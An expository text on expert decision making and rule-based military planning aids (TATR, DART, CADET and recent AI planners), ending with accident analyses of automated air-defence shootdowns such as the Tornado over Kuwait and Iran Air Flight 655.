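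One commander went through these steps in under a minute when he found a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. Turning her over would have endangered her and the crew, and he thought attaching it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reasons and could not find a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and ordered the crew to use it.

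The belt was too big for her. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, an option he had never considered. His way of deciding always gave him something to do next, but it did not guarantee the best choice. Simon used the term satisficing for taking the first option that is good enough.

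Chess allows a more direct test because stronger players can score the moves. In an experiment that Klein describes, 16 players thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves to be worth playing, but the first move a player considered was one of those 20 in 41 of 64 cases. In another study, experts blundered on 8 per cent of their moves at normal speed and 7 per cent with about six seconds per move. For weaker players, the rate rose from 11 to 25 per cent.

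Klein also cites an experiment by Driskell, Salas and Hall, who trained experienced Navy officers to scan all the relevant information systematically and review it before deciding. These officers did worse than others who could look at only what they needed, in any order. But people with more time may benefit from a formal method. In two earlier experiments that Klein and colleagues mention, people trained in analytical strategies improved when they had enough time, but not when the researchers rushed them.

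Klein suggested that recognition suits experienced people when time is short, conditions are changing and goals are ill-defined. Comparing options makes more sense when people have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others, or need to settle a conflict between colleagues with different priorities. The ship's month in the strait partly fits both descriptions, because its goals are ill-defined but the staff has days to plan and several governments to satisfy. Klein called these conditions speculative, and they do not determine which method the staff should use.

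### Displays for decisions under stress

The US Navy applied some of these ideas in Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a programme it set up after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The researchers observed teams in a simulator whose linked consoles recorded what each person did, which avoided some of the problems of relying on memory.

Even experienced teams sometimes lost awareness of the situation. Some people misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and some kept their first assessment of an aircraft despite new information. People also confused track 7003 with track 7033, and an officer cannot recognise a situation reliably when looking at the wrong track.

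Morrison and colleagues designed displays to help the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. They wanted to present the available data better and leave the decisions to people. One display plotted a track's height and distance over time alongside the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline, with the best time for each. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, including the assumptions behind it. For example, it might show an officer who considered an aircraft a threat that this assessment assumed the aircraft was armed.

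Eight expert teams tested an early version. Each worked through two scenarios with the new displays and two without, and the researchers varied the order. The results were mixed but mostly favourable:

- With the displays, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks in the early and middle parts of the scenarios. There was no real difference late on, when the threats may have been more obvious.
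- They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.
- They issued about as many warnings as before and aimed their fire-control radar at about as many aircraft.
- They spent less time passing basic sensor data to one another, but the share of their talk that concerned the critical tracks did not change significantly.

The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual displays, so the improvement may have come from clearer graphics rather than from the theory of recognition. The experts who helped with the study also disagreed about part of the scoring because, even in a scripted simulation, they could not fully agree on what a good crew should do. The rules of engagement called for warnings at certain times, but several experts argued that a commander might reasonably withhold a warning to avoid provoking an aircraft that did not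 seem dangerous.

One display came closer than the others to an expert rule. It used coloured squares to show how well a track's speed, height and other features matched a template for known threats. Officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The fault may have been in that display rather than in templates generally, since officers match features themselves. But they asked for changes that would let them see each track alongside related tracks and overrule the computer's priorities, which may explain why they disliked the display.

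### Why interviews yield incomplete rules

A designer who wants a rule for fighting a house fire will probably hear that the crew should attack the seat of the fire. One of the fire commanders did this by sending a crew inside with a hose. When the interviewers asked why he had not sent the hose around the back and through a window, which might have been faster, he explained that this would have driven the fire further into the house. He then added exceptions. Put in the form of a program, the rule would now look something like this:

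```
IF       a house is on fire
THEN     take a hose inside and attack the seat of the fire
UNLESS   nobody is in the house
OR       the house is not worth saving
OR       an attack from inside would endanger neighbouring buildings
```

In those cases, attacking from the back may be better. The exceptions came up only because the interviewers asked about an alternative he had not considered at the time. Each also requires its own judgment, and whether a house is worth saving is partly a question of values.

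Some cues are also hard to put into words. A commander at a burning plastics factory ordered his crew off the roof because it felt spongy. Every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, and Klein and colleagues concluded that people can learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs. Other cues are easier to state once somebody asks. The same commander expected the smoke to turn white within about 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the seat of the fire.

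A third difficulty is that the goal may change. At an apartment building, a commander found a fire climbing a laundry chute from the basement and sent a hose to the second floor to stop it. When he saw smoke at the front of the building, he realised the fire had reached the top floor and was spreading along it. His main aim changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and the front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became vital. A commander following rules written only for putting out the fire would have kept looking for the best place to send the hose.

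The choice of experts can also distort the rules. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warned that the most skilled people may be too busy for long interviews or reluctant to talk about their work. Organisations may recommend people by rank, which is only loosely related to skill, and experts may avoid contradicting one another in public. Klein and MacGregor therefore preferred to ask about difficult incidents rather than general procedures, because expertise often shows only in cases that the textbook leaves out.

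Hamill and Stewart (1986), in *Modeling the Acquisition and Representation of Knowledge for Distributed Tactical Decision Making*, gave naval commanders a wartime scenario in the Indian Ocean and asked each for a plan, including the duties he would delegate to a watch officer. They then turned the answers into rule sets that they could test on further scenarios. This method can expose gaps that an interview would miss, though they recognised that people do not always do what they say or think they do.

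They also pointed out that adding rules has a drawback, because the more conditions doctrine covers, the more the choice of rule depends on how each commander perceives those conditions. Two captains with the same thousand rules may still act differently if one thinks a patrol boat is attacking and the other thinks it is fleeing.

### Recognition as a store of rules

Klein and colleagues classified none of the fire commanders' 156 decisions as following a procedural rule, but they counted something as a procedural rule only if a complete novice could safely apply it regardless of context. Their finding therefore does not show that no set of rules could produce such decisions. They admitted that rules that can include context are very hard to distinguish from pattern recognition, and described their own model as an "if x, then y" strategy in which the difficult part is knowing when x applies.

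Simon held that intuition is nothing more than recognition, in which a familiar cue calls up an answer from memory, much as in his design for ill-structured problems. He and his colleagues estimated that a chess master can recognise tens of thousands of patterns. On this view, an experienced fire commander also has a very large number of if-then pairs in memory, and interviewers recover only a few of them.

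In one of the fires Klein's team studied, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the seat of the fire, but it had little effect. He noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein's team inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which usually go together. If they were right, an engineer could write a rule for that pattern and connect it to heat and sound sensors, although the officer could not state the rule.

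A program can also learn patterns from examples without anybody stating them. AlphaZero's trained network suggests promising chess moves, and a search then follows them forward, much as a commander thinks of an action and imagines the result. Both combine recognition with simulation, though the program examines far more possibilities. Programmers have also modelled naval crews directly, although imitating a team's work is easier than matching its judgment. Calfee and Rowe's *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* describes a program that simulates an Aegis team defending a group of ships.

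The field studies therefore show that the rules people can state are incomplete, but not that the decisions are impossible to compute. The incompleteness is still a serious problem for designers of expert rule sets, because these systems depend on what specialists can state. A learning program avoids that problem but needs many past cases with reliable outcomes.

### When experience deserves trust

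Human experts also need reliable outcomes to learn from. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains cues reliably related to what happens next and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

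Firefighters often meet both conditions, since a commander usually learns within minutes whether the water reached the fire. People who forecast political events years ahead usually meet neither. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities where the outcome is uncertain but good moves still reliably improve the odds. That seems right for much of tactics, but it does not mean every commander has had a chance to learn which moves are good.

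The crew of the ship in the strait get prompt feedback from firing at drones, but much less from identifying aircraft. If they warn 200 aircraft over several months and all 200 turn away, they may conclude that warnings work or that they are good at spotting threats. But the result would be the same if every aircraft had been harmless. Unless somebody finds out what the pilots intended, even thousands of tracks may teach the crew very little about recognising an attacker.

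The staff who plan the ship's operations for the month get even less feedback. A senior officer may plan only a few such operations in a career, each against a different opponent, and may move to another post before the results are clear.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals may be skilled in some parts of their work but not in others, without knowing which parts those are. A captain who is rightly confident in judging an incoming missile may feel just as sure about how insurers will react to a patrol.

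## Experiments with rule-based planning aids

By the early 1980s, US defence agencies were paying for programs built from the rules that officers could state. The builders knew these rules were incomplete, but they hoped the programs could still help a hurried staff and that officers would correct the rules as they used them.

### TATR and the enemy's airfields

In an air war, planners choose each day which targets to attack the next day. RAND's tactical air target recommender (TATR) was a program for planning attacks on enemy airfields. In *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting*, Callero, Gorlin and colleagues (1981) set out to test whether an expert system would improve targeting. Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) describe the final version in *TATR*. Air Force targeting officers supplied the rules, watched what the program did with them, and revised them several times.

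TATR stored 80 or more facts about each airfield, such as the number of aircraft shelters and the height of the cloud. Its rules were in ROSIE, a RAND programming language close enough to English for officers to read. The rule for rating parked aircraft as a target, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
IF the airfield has aircraft in the open, rate them by their share of all its aircraft:
     more than 25 per cent     excellent
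     more than 20 per cent     very good
     more than 15 per cent     good
     otherwise                 unrecommended
```

To produce a plan, the program went through six steps:

1. It rated every target on every airfield, including fuel tanks, bomb stores and maintenance hangars.
2. For each target it recommended, it found the combinations of aircraft, bombs and tactics that policy allowed, and calculated how many aircraft would achieve the desired damage.
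3. It picked the combination with the lowest expected losses.
4. It estimated how many sorties (flights by single aircraft) the airfield could launch before and after the attack.
5. It ranked the airfields by the reduction in sorties.
6. It showed the plan to the user, who could change it and have the effects recalculated.

The fourth step was to find the bottleneck. If an airfield has enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, fuel for 100 and maintenance for 150, it can fly 100. TATR displayed these figures as it worked, so a user could see which resource set the limit and then read the rule behind it.

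In a sample session, TATR recommended sending 24 aircraft against five targets on one airfield, which would cut its capacity over two days from 640 sorties to 238. The user then asked about attacking only three of the targets, a useful comparison that would be tedious to work out by hand. That attack would use 16 aircraft and still remove 387 sorties, so the other eight aircraft added only 15 to the reduction.

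At a second airfield in the same session, TATR rated the hardened bomb stores and fuel tanks as excellent targets and the area where crews load munitions as only good. Attacking all three with 14 aircraft would remove 14 sorties, but attacking only the loading area with four aircraft would remove just as many, because the airfield had more bombs and fuel than it could use in two days. Callero and colleagues explain that the rating rules considered more than sorties and that the user was free to ignore the other factors. The program therefore rated targets and ranked airfields by different criteria, and the user had to notice the difference.

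The user also chose the period, the desired level of damage and the objective, which could be to reduce sorties for days, suppress them for hours, or destroy a special capability such as nuclear weapons. The user could reorder the list, since 98 sorties from one airfield might be a greater threat than 138 from another. TATR left out escorts and the aircraft that suppress air defences. Someone else had already decided that attacking airfields was a good use of the air force that day.

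The final report demonstrates TATR on four airfields from a training exercise, using made-up weapons data. It includes no trial comparing the program with unaided officers, so it does not show whether TATR improved targeting.

### Brittleness and the cost of more rules

Engineers call a program brittle if it works well on the cases its designers foresaw but fails abruptly on others, usually with no sign that anything is wrong. Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project to give computers common sense, liked to cite a car loan program that approved a teenager who claimed to have spent 20 years in the same job. Each answer was acceptable on its own, and the designers had not thought to compare the applicant's age with the years of employment.

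TATR's rule for parked aircraft has a similar weakness. It rates them by the share in the open, so three of eight aircraft at a small airfield (37.5 per cent) are an excellent target, while 22 of 150 at a large one (14.7 per cent) are unrecommended. The program would not calculate how to attack the 22, yet if one more aircraft were in the open, the rating would rise to good. Callero and colleagues do not report this happening, and an officer reading the screen might well have caught it. But the display would not have marked the large airfield's rating as less certain than any other.

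The obvious fix is to add another rule, which might rate any group of more than 20 exposed aircraft as excellent. The enemy could then put out 21 plywood decoys, and the designers would have to add a further rule to account for decoys.

Each added rule may also change the effect of the existing ones. In TATR, for example, one policy rule bars two of the program's three types of aircraft, the F-4X and the F-16X, from airfields more than 400 nautical miles away, which leaves only the F-111X. Another allows only the F-4X and the F-111X, each with a particular bomb load, to attack hardened fuel tanks in good weather. If a commander who is short of the F-111X's load adds a rule reserving it for other targets, no aircraft can attack hardened fuel tanks at the distant airfields in good weather. No single rule prohibits these attacks, and a tester who tries the new rule on a nearby airfield will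 find nothing wrong, because the F-4X can still attack the tanks there.

A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500. Most pairs do not interact, and designers can reduce the number to check by dividing the rules into separate groups, as RAND did. But somebody still has to establish which pairs are harmless, and some problems, such as the bomb shortage, involve three rules together. The difficulty is mainly the money and time that testing takes. A navy or air force with enough money can keep a large rule set in order if the task is stable, but if the task changes every month, testers may not be able to keep up.

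Some researchers replaced sharp thresholds with probabilities. *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models* (Ben-Bassat, 2013), written in the 1980s, describes a program for working out what an enemy is doing. It lists hypotheses, updates their probabilities as reports arrive, and requests whichever new information is worth most for its cost. For example, the program might start with an even chance of an attack in the north or the south. If a report of bridging equipment is four times as likely when the attack is coming in the north, receiving that report raises the probability of a northern attack to 80 per cent.

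This removes the jump at 15 per cent, but the hypotheses have to cover every possibility. If the enemy is only holding an exercise and exercises aren't on the list, the program still gives 80 per cent for the north. The program also needs a rule for when to stop collecting reports and commit to a conclusion. Ben-Bassat wrote that good rules for this were "still in their infancies".

### Strategic Computing and DART

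TATR's sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's main funder of speculative research. In 1983, with TATR nearly finished, DARPA launched a much larger programme called Strategic Computing. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. The programme aimed to produce faster computers and better AI, and to prove them in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA originally expected the naval system to need about 20,000 rules, and planned for it to work out what an enemy intended and suggest a response.

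The Navy got a narrower program that worked, called FRESH. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, it tracked which ships were ready for duty and proposed replacements when one dropped out. Staff had previously done this by hand, which took hours of searching. A parallel project with the Army produced prototype planning aids for large ground forces. Neither project produced a program that could assess the enemy in the commander's place, though finding a replacement ship is also part of running a fleet and probably comes up more often.

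The best-known success of AI planning in this period was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which US forces used to plan transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at once and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had more than repaid its 30 years of investment in AI. No independent audit supports that claim, but planners adopted DART during a crisis, when they had little patience for unhelpful tools.

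Moving an army to the Gulf came close to meeting all six of Simon's requirements:

- There was a definite test, since every unit had a date by which it had to arrive and every ship and port had a limited capacity.
- A database could represent the situation as a list of units, ports, vehicles and dates.
- The moves were limited to choices such as sending a unit by sea rather than air, or a day later.
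- Most new information, such as a delayed ship, changed an entry that already existed.
- Planners knew roughly how fast ships sail and how quickly ports unload, and Iraq did little to disturb either.
- A computer could recalculate a plan quickly enough for the staff to try several.

If six ships are due on the same day at a port that can unload only four a day, two will have to wait, and everybody can agree that the plan needs changing. DART could show that the tanks would arrive a week late, but commanders still had to decide whether to go ahead without them, as well as which forces to send and in what order.

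Much of DART's value came from letting planners edit a large database and quickly test the result in a transport simulation. Because it was not mainly a collection of experts' if-then rules, it is better evidence for formal specifications than for expert rule sets. It also supports the view that deployment suits computers, which critics of the US planning system concede.

### Deciding in advance whether a task suits rules

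FRESH and DART suited their tasks, but a sponsor would like to know whether a program will suit its task before paying for it. In *Development of the Expert System Domain Advisor and Analysis Tool*, a study for the US Air Force, Arndt (1991) complained that designers had to build an expert system to find out whether the task was suitable for one.

Designers at the time usually chose projects by a weighted score. They rated a project's worth, its risk, whether employees would accept it, whether a solution was available, whether there was an easier one, and whether experts could teach the skill. With equal weights, a project that scores 9 out of 10 on the first five criteria and 1 on the last gets 46 out of 60, which looks promising even though the experts cannot teach the program what it needs to know.

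Arndt wanted to compare the task with the technology one ability at a time. Jay Horn's earlier Domain Suitability Analysis Tool gathered a description of the task from people who did it. The description used a psychological model that classifies mental work by its content, the operation performed on it and the product. Arndt surveyed builders of expert systems to draw up a matching profile of what such systems could do. His tool then compared the two profiles and gave a yes-or-no recommendation, an explanation of likely problems, and further detail about the task. The recommendation came from a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following stated rules.

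The list of trouble spots improves on a single total because it would show the failing score for teaching. But the tool relies on its users' description of the task, so screening works best after somebody has settled what the task is. If the staff of the ship in the strait said their job was to schedule patrols so that a tanker is never more than an hour from help, the tool might reasonably recommend an expert system. The same staff could have described the job as reassuring an ally, which would have produced a different profile.

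### Programs that criticise plans

In the late 1990s, DARPA returned to the problem of building large collections of knowledge. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes an effort by more than 15 universities, laboratories and companies to make them easier to build and reuse. DARPA evaluated the technology on two "challenge problems", one about international crises and the other about the battlefield. The overriding goal was a library of ready-made parts that builders could combine and adapt for new tasks, which Cohen and colleagues warned was "not immediately achievable".

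In one battlefield task, a program had to find the strengths and weaknesses of a course of action supplied by a human planner. *An Innovative Application from the DARPA Knowledge Bases Programs* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2001) describes Disciple-COA, a program for this task that an officer could teach by working through examples. It took its basic vocabulary, including the types of unit and terrain, from Cyc. The officer showed it how to break a large question into smaller ones. To judge whether a plan achieves surprise, for example, one might ask whether the enemy has scouts who could see the main attack, and then whether the plan assigns anyone to deal with them. The program turned each example into a general rule.

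Tecuci and colleagues report good results from several intensive studies. In a trial at Fort Leavenworth in 1999, four officers with no experience of building such systems had about 16 hours of training. Each then spent about three hours teaching the program to judge plans by two of the Army's principles of war, offensive action and security, and added 26 rules. This was much faster than earlier systems, which took years of interviews to build. But the three hours do not include the earlier work of building the program's vocabulary and writing the model of how to criticise a plan that the researchers gave the officers.

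Criticism is also easier to score than planning. Two experts may disagree about the best plan but agree that a particular plan leaves a flank unguarded, so an evaluator can compare a program's criticisms with theirs. The commander still has to decide how much an unguarded flank matters if guarding it would weaken the main attack. In *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action*, Cohen claimed only that computers could understand plans well enough to serve as assistants in command and control, which seems about right for these programs.

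### CADET against a human staff

Scoring a whole plan is harder. Andriole (1986), in *The Design and Development of an Intelligent Planning Aid*, filmed six US Army officers planning a defence and used the results to design an aid called TACPLAN. He asked how to recognise a good plan, since good plans can fail through bad luck, and answered that planners should follow a process likely to get the best result available. He had not yet tested the aid.

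In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) asked senior officers to grade plans without knowing who or what had produced them. Their program, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which dates from the late 1990s, filled in the details of an attack that a commander had outlined.

The commander's outline was a sketch and a short statement. In CADET's format this became 2 to 20 main tasks, a list of 5 to 50 units, a map with the usable routes, and the required timing. The user could also specify what the enemy would probably do. CADET then broke the tasks into smaller ones, assigned units, found routes, and estimated losses and supplies. It did this a few activities at a time, because timing and routes affect each other. It could produce a plan with up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds.

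CADET used rules to account for the enemy. For example, when one unit passes through another's lines to attack, both are easy targets for artillery, so a rule looked for enemy guns within range and added their fire to the plan. Further rules sent scouts to find those guns and assigned friendly artillery to hit them. CADET stopped after this sequence of action, reaction and counteraction because anything later was too uncertain to be worth planning. It did not compare alternatives at each step. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that this is dangerous, because a sensible enemy will hold fire if firing would expose its guns to destruction, and a large part of the plan will then be wrong.

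CADET also left users to decide what to do when a plan broke a constraint. It finished the plan and highlighted the problem but did not try to repair it. Users often knew a workaround that was not in the program, or decided to accept the risk. They treated the constraints as negotiable, as Goel's designers did with their clients' requirements.

For the main trial, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the plans human staffs had written for them. CADET produced plans from the same outlines, and a retired officer edited 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. The researchers made two versions of every plan, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made, to see whether judges were prejudiced against computers. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans on a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality.

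| | Human staff | CADET with an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Average grade in its original style | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Working time per plan | about 16 person-hours | about 0.4 person-hours |

The difference between 4.4 and 4.2 is far too small to be statistically significant, but the grades varied so widely that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate difference. With 36 gradings in all and a standard deviation of about 2, a rough 95 per cent range for the difference runs from CADET being 1.5 points worse to 1 point better. The result rules out CADET being much worse but does not establish that the two were equal.

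Presentation may have mattered as much as content. The staff plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and about 5.0, a figure inferred from the published averages, when tidied to look computer-made. Some judges also disliked CADET's plans for being too detailed, apparently because they thought officers had wasted time writing out the detail.

The time saved is much larger than the uncertainty about it. The 16 hours is an estimate from people who had watched similar exercises, not a recorded time, and the 0.4 hours leaves out the time needed to enter the commander's outline. If the staff took 10 hours and entering the outline took one, CADET would still be about seven times as fast.

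Both sides began with the commander's outline, in which a human had already chosen the objective, the main effort and the general route, so the trial compared them only on the work that follows. Kott and colleagues had considered using game theory to generate a strategy automatically but rejected it, partly because the plan had to follow the commander's. They also found the rules for breaking down activities the most expensive part of the program to write and maintain. Nobody fought the battles, even in simulation, so the grades measure only how good the plans looked to experienced officers.

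A second trial tested whether such tools would make officers plan by rote. At Fort Leavenworth, a team of eight officers planned a brigade operation by hand while another eight used a set of aids that included CADET. The second team finished much sooner with work of similar quality. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, concluded that the experiment had dispelled worries about creativity and that the technology was ready for use in the near future. One team on each side is thin evidence for those conclusions, because if the officers with the computers happened to be more imaginative, the effect of their ability would have been attributed to the software.

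### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent designs combine rules with programs that learn from data. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose one for the South Korean military. They want to keep rules because officers can read them and check them against doctrine, and add learned models because they adapt better to new situations. A language model would read the orders from higher headquarters and help with mission analysis, and other models would predict the enemy's actions. Park and colleagues warn that an error in that prediction will spoil the plans built on it. They present a design, not a trial, and note that public evaluations of complete systems remain scarce, largely because of military secrecy.

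The US Air Force has released a few figures from its own experiments. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans were wrong. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the algorithms' plans "for the foreseeable future".

A later experiment, DASH-3, went better. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The programs were up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes, and 97 per cent of the best program's courses of action were viable and valid. The officer in charge said his team had seen no hallucinations (plausible but invented statements).

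Even if the true gap is smaller than 49 points, this is a stronger result than CADET's, which only matched a staff. But the Air Force compared the best program with the human planners as a whole. If three programs had scored 97, 60 and 50 per cent, it could have announced the same 97. The figures also combine rule-based programs with those that learn, so it is unclear how much hand-written rules contributed. And "viable" means only that a plan could work. A plan to escort every tanker through the strait could pass that test even if the government had sent the ship there only to watch.

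## Accident reports from fielded air-defence systems

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with programs that label tracks and, in some modes, fire missiles. When one of these systems shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators collect recordings, wreckage and testimony. They can often establish which rule the program applied and how the crew interpreted the result.

### Omission, malfunction and misreading

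A wrong shot can have three causes. In an omission, the specification leaves out or misstates something that matters, and the system follows it. In a malfunction, the system departs from its specification. In a misreading, the system displays the right information but people misinterpret it. Only an omission counts directly against the idea that a formal specification can cover the decision. Engineers can repair a malfunction without changing the specification, and a misreading may even be a reason to automate more of the work.

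The causes can overlap, as in 1991 at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a battery of Patriots, the US Army's main air-defence missiles, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding cites the official audit, which traced the failure to the software. The program counted time in tenths of a second, and the binary number it used for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The clock error was a malfunction that stemmed from an omission, since the designers had not expected a battery to run for so long without a restart.

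### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. Both crew members died. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

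The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. In outline, and without its numerical thresholds, the rule was:

```
IF     the flight profile fits an anti-radiation missile
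AND    the track gives no valid identification reply
THEN   display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile
```

The Tornado met the first condition when it began its descent towards the airfield. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft met the second condition because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The fault may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit.

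The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement for self-defence and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The classification criteria had gaps, and so did the rules of engagement, which did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Tornado's identification equipment had malfunctioned, and a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the shot. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The board did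 not find that anyone had misread the display.

The rule was at fault as well as the broken equipment, because a rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility is only as reliable as the friendly side's equipment. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises before. It also counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If 1 per cent of friendly flights fail to reply, there are about 45 silent friendly flights for every missile. The system then has to rely almost entirely on the flight profile to tell them apart, and the programmers had defined that part of the rule too broadly.

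Narrower criteria, limited to Iraq's known weapons, might have missed a new type of missile if Iraq had secretly bought one. This is Parnas's point about assumptions that an enemy can change.

### A missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, with the computers still in automatic mode, to allow a second check before any launch. Less than two weeks later, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. A battery in automatic mode fires when it has a ready launcher and a hostile track, and one of the batteries launched a missile. The missile, which uses its own seeker on the final approach, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

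The false track was a malfunction. The officer meant the order "ready" as an instruction to prepare, but the software treated it as permission to fire. This exposed something closer to an omission, because the automatic mode gave people few points at which to intervene. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for over 35 years, thought this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

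Hawley traces Patriot crews' trust in the automatic mode to its history. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had far less traffic to sort through. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army came away confident, then shortened the training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley had warned against relying on the mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. However, the Defense Science Board also found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

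The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Air Force's immediate response was to forbid Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. It was partly luck that Iraq launched no more of them.

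### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared. The ship shot it down seven minutes later, killing some 290 people. Investigators reconstructed the sequence from the ship's data tapes for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The times are in GMT and the distances in nautical miles:

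- **06:47** The radar detects the aircraft 47 miles away.
- **06:49** The crew begins radio warnings on a military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one. Nobody answers.
- **06:50** An operator's set briefly picks up a military identification code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters. Word spreads that the track is an F-14.
- **06:51** With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns back.
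- **06:52** The aircraft passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. The captain holds fire.
- **06:53** The aircraft comes within 15 miles. Late in this minute, an operator begins to report that it is descending.
- **06:54** The captain fires. Two missiles hit the aircraft 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

The tapes and the crew's reports disagree on almost everything that mattered:

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
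|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification | A civil code throughout | A code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had left his set pointing at the range of the airfield, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals further than normal. The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator who made them had a readout showing that the aircraft was climbing. Two medical officers suggested that stress and fatigue had led him to see what he expected of an attacking F-14. The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on his own console but trusted his colleagues.

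These were misreadings, so they are weak evidence against formal rules. A simple rule might have done better than the crew. Flight 655 met none of the four conditions in the sample rule for labelling a track "possible hostile". It was flying at about 380 knots, just under the rule's threshold, and at more than twice the height limit. It was also transmitting a civil code and was inside its airway.

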